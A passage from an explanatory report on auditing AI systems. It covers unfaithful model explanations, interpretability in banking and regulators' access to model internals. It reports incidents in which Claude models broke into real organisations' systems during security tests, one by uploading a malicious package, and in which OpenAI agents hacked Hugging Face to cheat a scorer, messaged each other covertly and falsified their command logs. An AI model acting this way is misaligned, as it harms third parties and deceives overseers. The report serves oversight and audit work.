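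Explanations that models give afterwards are even less complete. Karvonen and colleagues added hints to prompts, such as the user's opinion about who was at fault in a dispute or a professor's supposed answer to an exam question. When a hint changed the model's answer, they asked the model why it had given that answer. Qwen3-8B mentioned the hint in 1 per cent of these cases for the disputes and 9 per cent for the exam questions. For Qwen3.5-397B, a much larger model, the figures were 0 and 38 per cent.

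Karvonen and colleagues found no evidence that a model has special knowledge of its own decisions. They trained two small models on the same experimental results about one of them, and both learned to predict that model's behaviour equally well. Training models to write full explanations had mixed results. The explanations were confident and specific but often wrong, and they made the predictions of the strongest outside models worse.

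Lindsey reported in December 2026 that newer models also do more of their reasoning without writing it down. A lender that upgraded its model could therefore get better decisions but a less complete record of how the model reached them.

### Investigating a real incident

Anthropic found in 2026 that written reasoning can be misleading. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to the systems of three organisations. The models were doing security exercises that required them to break into a fictional company and find hidden information. The instructions said they had no internet access. But a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left the exercises connected to the internet, according to Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing*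 (2026).

The models repeatedly called the internet a simulation in their reasoning, and Anthropic at first took this as a sign that they had attacked real targets because they believed the internet was simulated. In September, Anthropic published a fuller assessment that added a fourth incident, and said it should not have made such strong claims about the models' beliefs "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

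The most serious case involved Claude Mythos 5, which uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public store for software written in Python. Fifteen outside systems installed it. One of them leaked a password, which the model used to enter a security company's database. Anthropic investigated the model's behaviour in four ways:

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Reading the written reasoning | The model clearly treated what it saw as evidence of the real internet in about 1% of actions. Separate copies, shown each result without the context, judged 79% of the results to come from real systems |
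| Interrupting the model with questions | It acknowledged possible harm 13% of the time, or 27% when told that its answer was a private note |
| Editing the record and rerunning the model | Adding signs that the internet was real made the model much more likely to say so (about 88% of reruns, up from 11%), but it still acted outside the exercise in about 45% |
| Reading activations | In 44 of the 234 actions where the text called the environment simulated, a natural-language autoencoder's descriptions contained a signal that it was real |

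The third row comes from reruns that began just before the model committed to uploading the package. These reruns are the best evidence about what caused the behaviour, because Anthropic changed one thing and measured the result. A stated belief that the internet was simulated doesn't explain the attack if the model attacks almost as often after that belief weakens. Only an explicit message that the target was a live system on the public internet stopped the model from uploading the package by its original route. Even then, it looked for a simulated alternative in 22 per cent of reruns.

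The activations provided weaker evidence. A second tool, the T-lens, measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually come before a particular word. It found signs of words such as "perhaps" at 11.6 per cent of positions in sentences describing the environment as simulated, compared with 8.2 per cent in similar sentences. Anthropic also looked for signs that the model was making excuses, and found them consistently in 4 per cent of 2,430 answers to questions. But a phrase such as "building a justification for continuing" could just describe the text, since the model was writing an argument for carrying on.

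Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5 had interpreted the evidence in a biased way and acted recklessly. It found no evidence that the model was explicitly aware of being dishonest. It called the internal evidence inconclusive on its own and only "weakly suggestive" that the model's statements did not fully reflect its internal state. It could not identify a single root cause in the model's training.

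The investigation of another model, Claude Opus 4.7, shows how much investigators can learn without examining activations. This model recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise. More evidence that the company was real barely changed its behaviour. A notice that access was forbidden reduced how often it interacted with the company's system from about 69 to 23 per cent, and a direct instruction from the operator reduced this to zero. The model's behaviour therefore depended on whether it appeared to have permission.

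For experiments like these, the investigator needs the original record of the task, which in these cases contained up to 2,000 actions. The investigator also has to restart the model partway through the task and sometimes alter its reasoning, which an ordinary chat window does not allow. Anthropic warns that the edited records do not perfectly reproduce the original conditions. It also says that in practice it trusts written reasoning and answers to questions most, because researchers have the most experience interpreting them. That preference is odd after the July mistake, though in September Anthropic checked the reasoning and answers against other evidence.

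Written reasoning can mislead automated monitors too. One of Anthropic's monitoring systems flagged only about 1 per cent of Mythos 5's actions when it could read the reasoning, which led it to treat the targets as simulated. It flagged about half when the reasoning was removed. Anthropic was investigating its own product, but it has agreed to let METR, an independent evaluation group, examine all four incidents with wide access to records and staff.

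### Attempts in banking

Banks have a practical reason to want this kind of evidence. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (2026), a survey of AI agents that trade, asks whether a firm can attest to why an agent made a particular trade. It classes the agent's own reasoning as "management representation", the auditors' term for what a company's managers tell them. Auditors don't rely on such statements alone. The survey lists a firm's internal records as a separate level of evidence.

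Golgoon, Filom and Kannan (2024), in *Mechanistic interpretability of large language models*, were among the first to propose studying network internals for financial services. Tatsat and Shater, who work at Barclays but write in their own names, took the idea further. To look for bias in the text of loan applications, they wrote a few biased sentences and found the sparse autoencoder features that were most active on them. They then measured what share of the active features in new texts belonged to this group.

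The sentence "Loan denied due to high default rates among female entrepreneurs" scored 0.36 for bias and was flagged for review. A sentence about assessing an application on income and debt scored 0.25 and passed. The gap is fairly small, and Tatsat and Shater show only five invented examples, in which a human reader could see the bias at once. More importantly, the score measures biased language in a text, not whether the model used that bias in a decision. The activation tools in the CHIVE study had the same weakness.

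In another experiment, they did change the model's output, by strengthening a feature associated with credit risk while Google's Gemma-2B classified financial news. The number of "very positive" statements it classified correctly rose from 654 to 953. This is better evidence that the feature can affect the model's judgement, although the paper gives no comparison with strengthening an unrelated feature. The experiment also doesn't show what part the feature played in any of the original classifications.

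In 2025, Tatsat and Shater wrote that financial firms had not yet widely adopted these methods. The trade publication Risk.net published their work as a technical paper, *Beyond the black box* (Tatsat and Shater, 2026), in September 2026. *Barclays built a system to spot AI agents that might go rogue* (Mannix, 2026), published that October, describes a research setup at the bank that reads the internals of AI agents and flags those about to do something risky. *Ariye Shater and Hariom Tatsat on AI explainability* (Cesa and Cardona Castellanos, 2026) is an interview with the two analysts about their monitoring method.

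This kind of warning can be useful even if nobody knows exactly what caused it. If the bank pauses a payment and a person finds nothing wrong, the false alarm wastes a few minutes. But a customer who receives a false reason for a refusal may spend months correcting the wrong thing, so giving a reason requires stronger evidence than raising an alarm.

### Could an applicant be given an internal reason?

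Suppose the lender's model refuses the applicant with the guarantor in 26 of 30 reruns. A description of its activations mentions doubts about where the guarantor lives. When the lender deletes the sentence containing his address, the model refuses in only 2 of 30 reruns. Deleting other sentences of similar length makes no difference. The lender can then truthfully tell the applicant that the sentence about the address led to the refusal.

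The description of the activations led to the experiment, but the applicant doesn't need to see that description. The reruns are the evidence for the reason, and she can understand them without knowing what an activation is. If the deletion had changed nothing, the lender should have discarded the description, however convincing it sounded. The lender should also test the model's written reasoning before copying it into the letter.

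*Distributional AGI Safety* (2025) similarly concludes that studying the internals of AI agents improves the auditing of their decisions but "cannot yet replace" comprehensive tests of behaviour.

Internal evidence could add more when no single edit to the application isolates the cause. The applicant might suspect the model treated her as a foreigner because of many small clues, such as her phrasing, previous addresses and guarantor's name. Removing any one of them might change nothing, and removing them all would leave a very different application. An investigator could instead leave the text unchanged and suppress the direction in the activations that represents foreign origin. If most refusals then became approvals, and suppressing random directions had no such effect, she would have good grounds for a complaint.

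She could not run this experiment herself, and a letter about a suppressed direction would mean little to her. Someone with access to the model would have to run it for her and explain in ordinary language that her apparent origin had probably counted against her in the model's decision.

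## What regulators can demand and what they can conclude

To test whether an applicant's apparent origin counted against her, an authority would need access to the model itself, including the ability to change its activations. It could get that access only through a law or an agreement with the developer.

### What European authorities may inspect

*Article 74* of the EU's AI Act gives national market surveillance authorities full access to a high-risk system's documentation and its training, validation and testing data, as far as their tasks require it. For a bank's loan model, the authority is normally the financial supervisor. Authorities can also demand the source code, but only if they need it to check the system against the Act and have found that audits based on the data and documents are not enough.

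Source code is different from weights. The code for the three-neuron loan network multiplies, adds and replaces negative totals with zero, and it would be the same whether the weight on neuron B were −3 or +3. Article 74 doesn't mention weights, so a provider could argue that the supervisor may read the program but not the numbers that determine its decisions.

Under the European Commission's *Annex VII*, a notified body, which is an independent organisation that certifies some high-risk systems before sale, can examine the trained model, "including its relevant parameters". It must first exhaust all other reasonable means, and trade secret law still applies. This power doesn't extend to credit-scoring systems, because their providers certify their own compliance. Verma and colleagues note that outsiders tend not to see internal audits as credible, partly because companies rarely share the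 results.

The EU has much stronger powers over general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission's AI Office can evaluate such a model to investigate systemic risks, or to check compliance when the provider's documents leave the question open. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lists the access the office can demand, including the weights, the servers that host the model, and the ability to inspect and modify the system's state while it is running. Evaluators can get as much access as the provider's own employees, which would be enough for ablations and activation patching.

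The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging of what the evaluators do, which makes it harder to identify test queries and falsify the answers. The Commission has been able to enforce its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025).

Developers of these models can voluntarily follow the code of practice to show that they comply with the Act. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the code's terms for outside evaluators, which also cover model internals. Developers who sign must give qualified evaluators adequate access, for example to activations, gradients, written reasoning and the versions of the model with the fewest safety measures. They don't need an outside evaluation if they show that their model is comparably safe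 to another, or if they make reasonable efforts to find an evaluator and fail.

The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed the main duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. It didn't postpone Article 74, but until those duties apply, a supervisor has no high-risk requirements to check the lender's model against. Even then, the rules will cover a private lender's existing system only if its design changes significantly. A lender that starts using a model in November 2027 could avoid them for years, and might dispute whether retraining counts as a design change.

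The same regulation gave the AI Office new powers over most systems whose developer also built the underlying general-purpose model. Its officials can enter business premises, copy records, question staff, and order a company to explain its system or to retain data and documents. A retention order could stop a company from deleting a model's weights during an investigation, if "data" includes weights. But these powers don't cover systems that banks provide for their financial services.

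### Bank supervisors and California

In April 2026, the three main American bank regulators replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) says it is most relevant to banks with over $30 billion in assets. The guidance covers how banks develop, validate and monitor their models, according to *Model Risk Management* (2026) from the OCC, which regulates national banks. Validation includes checking that a model's design is sound and comparing its predictions with actual outcomes. A bank can validate a model with documents, data and test results. The guidance gives supervisors no new right to inspect a network's internals.

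The guidance is also not binding, and regulators will not criticise a bank just for departing from it. KPMG's *Model Risk Management Revised Interagency Guidance* adds that regulators can still act if poor model management leads to violations of law or unsafe practices.

It excludes generative AI and AI agents because the regulators consider them too new and fast-changing. It would probably cover the lender's original three-neuron network, but it would not cover the replacement language model, which is far harder to audit. In April, the regulators said they planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI, including these newer systems.

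Where the guidance does apply, its principles hold even if a bank can't validate a supplier's model or get information from its developer, according to the law firm Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026). The bank therefore still has to manage the model's risk.

California's law on the most advanced models, SB 53, relies mainly on disclosure. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, explains that the law lets companies design their own risk management and requires them to disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies verify their claims. The law requires safety plans, disclosures and incident reports, but not access to a network's components. New York and Illinois have adopted similar frameworks.

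Goyal and colleagues point out that SB 53 requires companies to report only "critical safety incidents". The definition centres on death, injury and catastrophic risk from how a model behaves outside an evaluation. It did not cover the most serious known break-in by AI agents, which began during a test at OpenAI.

### Access by agreement

In the United States, outsiders get their deepest access through agreements with developers. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had given six staff members of METR, an independent evaluation group, access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (2026) names METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, although OpenAI can redact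 confidential information and ask for delays.

Voluntary commitments to the White House cover more companies. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026. Minimum standards for internal controls are due a month later, so the first auditors may start work before they know what standards to apply.

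Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits METR's daily access better than its authority. A bank examiner works for a public body with legal powers, and the bank can't end the arrangement, whereas METR depends on the developer's consent.

### Six days at OpenAI

An investigation in the summer of 2026 shows how much these terms matter. In July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, an online repository for AI models and datasets. The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test in which they had to break into software using a specified flaw. Some of the tasks were accidentally impossible. The agents were supposed to be isolated from each other, but they found a way to leave messages in a store of software packages they all used.

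Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), describes about 1,200 agents exchanging more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them joined the attack, mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could cheat.

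OpenAI and the investigators had agreed on seven questions, which covered the models involved, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, whether they concealed their actions, how they collaborated, and whether the test had contributed. OpenAI asked for the last question. The agreement excluded how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, the extent of the security breach, and the company's planned repairs. The investigators also didn't examine how the behaviour had arisen in training.

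More time and data changed what they found. They first had two days and about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. OpenAI invited them back twice and eventually gave them about 1,300. Until the third visit, they believed "PHASEONE" was a stage in one of the agents' projects, when it was actually part of the name of an agent that had assigned work to hundreds of others.

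The investigators couldn't query the main model because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident, so they couldn't edit the record and rerun the model from that point, as Anthropic had done when investigating its own incidents. Their account of the agents' motives depends heavily on the agents' written reasoning and messages. These are good evidence of what the agents planned together, but weaker evidence of what caused them to act.

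Some of the records were also false. In at least 96 transcripts, agents had made the record show one command while a different one ran. One agent appeared to run a command that should have printed "REAL", but the recorded output was "SPOOFTEST". The investigators found only small, obvious tests, but couldn't rule out subtler examples. A hash chain would not have helped, because these records were false when they were first written. An audit of an agent therefore needs records from a system that the agent can't access.

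OpenAI could redact any non-public information except the general scope and terms of the investigation. Its staff limited the published report to thirty verbatim excerpts of the agents' reasoning, down from more than a hundred in the private version. The investigators say they disclosed in the report any removal that was important to their conclusions. They also admit that the risk of discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future influenced some of their decisions during drafting and redaction.

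The report contains plenty of embarrassing detail and states its own limits, so a commenter on LessWrong's copy seems to go too far in arguing that OpenAI's control means nobody should call it independent. The bigger problem is the list of excluded questions. OpenAI answered some of them in its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, which the investigators didn't see before publication and had no mandate to check. OpenAI had hired the security company CrowdStrike to validate its main findings.

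According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's report shows that the company missed and failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI didn't learn of the breach until a week after it happened. A regulator deciding whether to penalise OpenAI would probably care more about these facts than about the agents' reasoning.

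### Trade secrets and independence

Developers have real reasons to limit access. A competitor with a copy of the weights would have the whole product. Goyal and colleagues cite research in which people used ordinary query access to extract training data or train a cheaper imitation. Letting auditors work only on the developer's machines reduces the risk but makes them depend on the developer for data, computing power and permission to return.

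Secrecy is a poor reason to refuse a fairness audit, because a lender can keep its weights private and still give the auditor nearly everything they need. Goyal and colleagues suggest that auditors and companies could negotiate, with more data or computing power making up for less access. But their test with falsified answers showed that this exchange doesn't work for every audit. A developer who wants others to accept a claim about a model's internals will have to let someone examine those internals.

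Auditors who work inside a company can also become too close to it. Lilian Edwards, a professor emerita of law, calls this arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture" in Krywko's interview with her for *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*. Maurice Chiodo, a Cambridge mathematician who says he has audited about 30 AI companies, worries that auditors will find it hard to criticise people they regard as friends. But he thinks auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are useless without someone to explain them. That is a good argument for working on site, if the auditors report to someone outside the company.

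The model may also respond differently to an insider. Krywko reports an experiment by Transluce in which models tended to answer more cautiously when the user appeared to be AI company staff. The effects were small on average, but an embedded auditor should still run some tests while posing as an ordinary customer.

The EU's rules on expert independence require the Commission, before appointing an expert, to consider any contracts the expert has had with the provider or with other providers over at least the previous 12 months. Such contracts don't automatically disqualify an expert. But the evaluators who know the leading models best are often those who have worked with their developers, so the Commission may have to choose between experience and independence.

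The EU also protects trade secrets when it proposes a fine. The accused provider gets redacted versions of the documents behind the preliminary findings, while named outside lawyers and technical experts can usually read the full file under confidentiality terms. In exceptional cases the Commission can withhold documents even from them. Evidence from another company's network could therefore support a fine without the provider's own engineers examining it.

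### Six claims and the evidence for them

Wider access doesn't always justify a stronger conclusion, because some claims are much harder to establish than others. In the table below, "high" confidence means a second auditor with the same evidence would very probably reach the same answer. "Low" means a clean result should change a regulator's mind only slightly. The ratings assume the records are genuine and the auditor has enough time.

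| Claim | Logs | Outside tests | Internal evidence | Confidence and reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The system treats two groups equally | Show past decisions for each group | Measure the present gap, with a margin of error | Adds little | High, because the gap is in the outputs |
| A past decision followed the rules | Show the input, version, output and any human override | Rerunning the same version checks the result and tests other inputs | Useful if many small clues affected the decision | High with a full log and the preserved model; low without them |
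| The model lacks a dangerous ability | Show only that no recorded user has brought it out | One success disproves the claim; failures support it only as far as the testers tried | Retraining can bring out dormant abilities | Moderate after serious attempts at retraining; otherwise low |
| The model has no hidden aim | May reveal an aim that has already affected behaviour | May reveal one, unless the model recognises the test | May suggest one, but finding nothing proves little | Low, because nobody knows how often these methods miss natural aims |
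| A particular factor caused an incident | Show the sequence of events | Reruns with one change identify what triggered the behaviour | Suggests causes to test; ablation can confirm some | Fairly high for triggers; low for why training produced the behaviour |
| A repair worked | Show whether the failure recurs in use | New cases limit how often it can still occur | Shows what changed and whether another part has taken over | High for common failures; moderate for rare ones |

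Fairness audits often lack data on which groups people belong to, and neither longer logs nor access to the model's weights can supply it. A lender may not know its applicants' ethnic origin, and European law restricts the processing of such data. The 2026 amendment to the AI Act lets deployers of high-risk systems process it to detect and correct bias, but only in exceptional cases where this is strictly necessary. Without that data, an auditor can submit pairs of invented applications with different names, but can't measure the gap in outcomes between real groups.

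To audit a past decision, the auditor first has to say which rule is at issue. Suppose the lender's policy is to refuse anyone with a debt above $10,000. If the log shows an accurate debt of $15,000 and a refusal, the decision followed the policy, but the model could still have refused because of the applicant's surname. The auditor could test that by rerunning the preserved model with another surname, since testing the lender's current model would only show how the new version behaves.

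It is easier to show that a model has a dangerous ability than to show that it lacks one. If a tester gets a model to produce a working plan for a cyberattack, the model has that ability, but a hundred failures may mean only that the tester used the wrong prompts. A model may also refuse to help with something it can do, so evaluators need versions with few safety measures. A regulator should record who did the testing, how long it took and whether the testers could retrain the model. It should also date its conclusion, since new tools or prompting methods may bring out an ability that earlier testers missed.

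A hidden aim is even harder to rule out. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 models have one, and that an auditing method finds half of them with no false alarms. Of the 950 models that pass the audit, 50 have a hidden aim, so passing lowers the chance of one from 10 per cent to about 5.3 per cent. A method that found 90 of the 100 would lower it to about 1.1 per cent. Auditors can estimate their detection rate only on planted aims, which may be easier or harder to find than natural ones. A regulator can reasonably use such an audit to decide where to look further, but shouldn't use it to certify that a model has no hidden aim.

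After an incident, it is usually easier to establish what happened than why. Without the main model, the investigators at OpenAI could say what the agents did with much more confidence than why they did it. Knowing what happened is enough for many urgent decisions, such as whether to suspend a system.

The number of clean tests needed to show that a repair worked depends on how often the fault occurred before. Suppose an assistant revealed a password in 1 of every 1,000 conversations before the repair. If it then passes 3,000 new tests, an auditor can be 95 per cent confident that the rate is no higher than 1 in 1,000, which was the rate before the repair. Showing a tenfold improvement would take about 30,000 clean tests. An auditor needs fewer tests when they are based on the situations that caused the fault. If the old model failed in half of those cases, 30 clean results on similar new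 ones would show, with the same confidence, that the repaired model fails in no more than about one in ten. Internal evidence can help confirm that the developer removed the mechanism behind the fault and didn't just train the model to pass the test.

### Finding the component and finding who is responsible

An auditor might one day trace a discriminatory refusal to a single component with high confidence, but that wouldn't show who should be held liable. A causal test estimates what would have happened if the component had been different, while liability usually depends on who had a duty, what they knew and what they could reasonably have done.

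In FunnelAudit, a method for auditing recommenders, every control has a named owner, but Li and colleagues say the resulting certificate does not establish intent, liability or a remedy. The authority reviewing the case chooses which changes the audit may consider, so two authorities can reach different results from the same record.

The Hugging Face attack had several causes: the main model was unusually persistent, some of its tasks were impossible, the package store let agents see each other's activity, and OpenAI had failed to act on earlier warnings. Changing any one of these might have prevented the attack, but they involve different kinds of responsibility. ExploitGym's makers had not meant to set impossible tasks. The package store was apparently never designed to keep users apart, so OpenAI was responsible for using it with agents that were supposed to be isolated. If researchers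 found the features that made the model so persistent, they would understand its behaviour better but still not know who at OpenAI saw the warnings or could have stopped the test.

The same is true of a component in the lender's model. Suppose an auditor finds that a feature for foreign addresses leads to refusals. The same feature, with the same effect on the applicant, can leave the lender in different legal positions. If the provider promised in its contract that it had tested for this, the lender may have a claim against the provider. If the provider warned against using the model for credit decisions, the lender's position is much weaker. If the lender substantially modified a high-risk system, Article 25 of the AI Act gives it the provider's duties as well.

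Technical evidence can still narrow the possibilities. If the provider's model works correctly until the lender's retriever gives it an outdated handbook page, the provider has a good defence. But to decide what the lender owes the applicant, a court would also need the contract, the test reports and staff messages about the problem.
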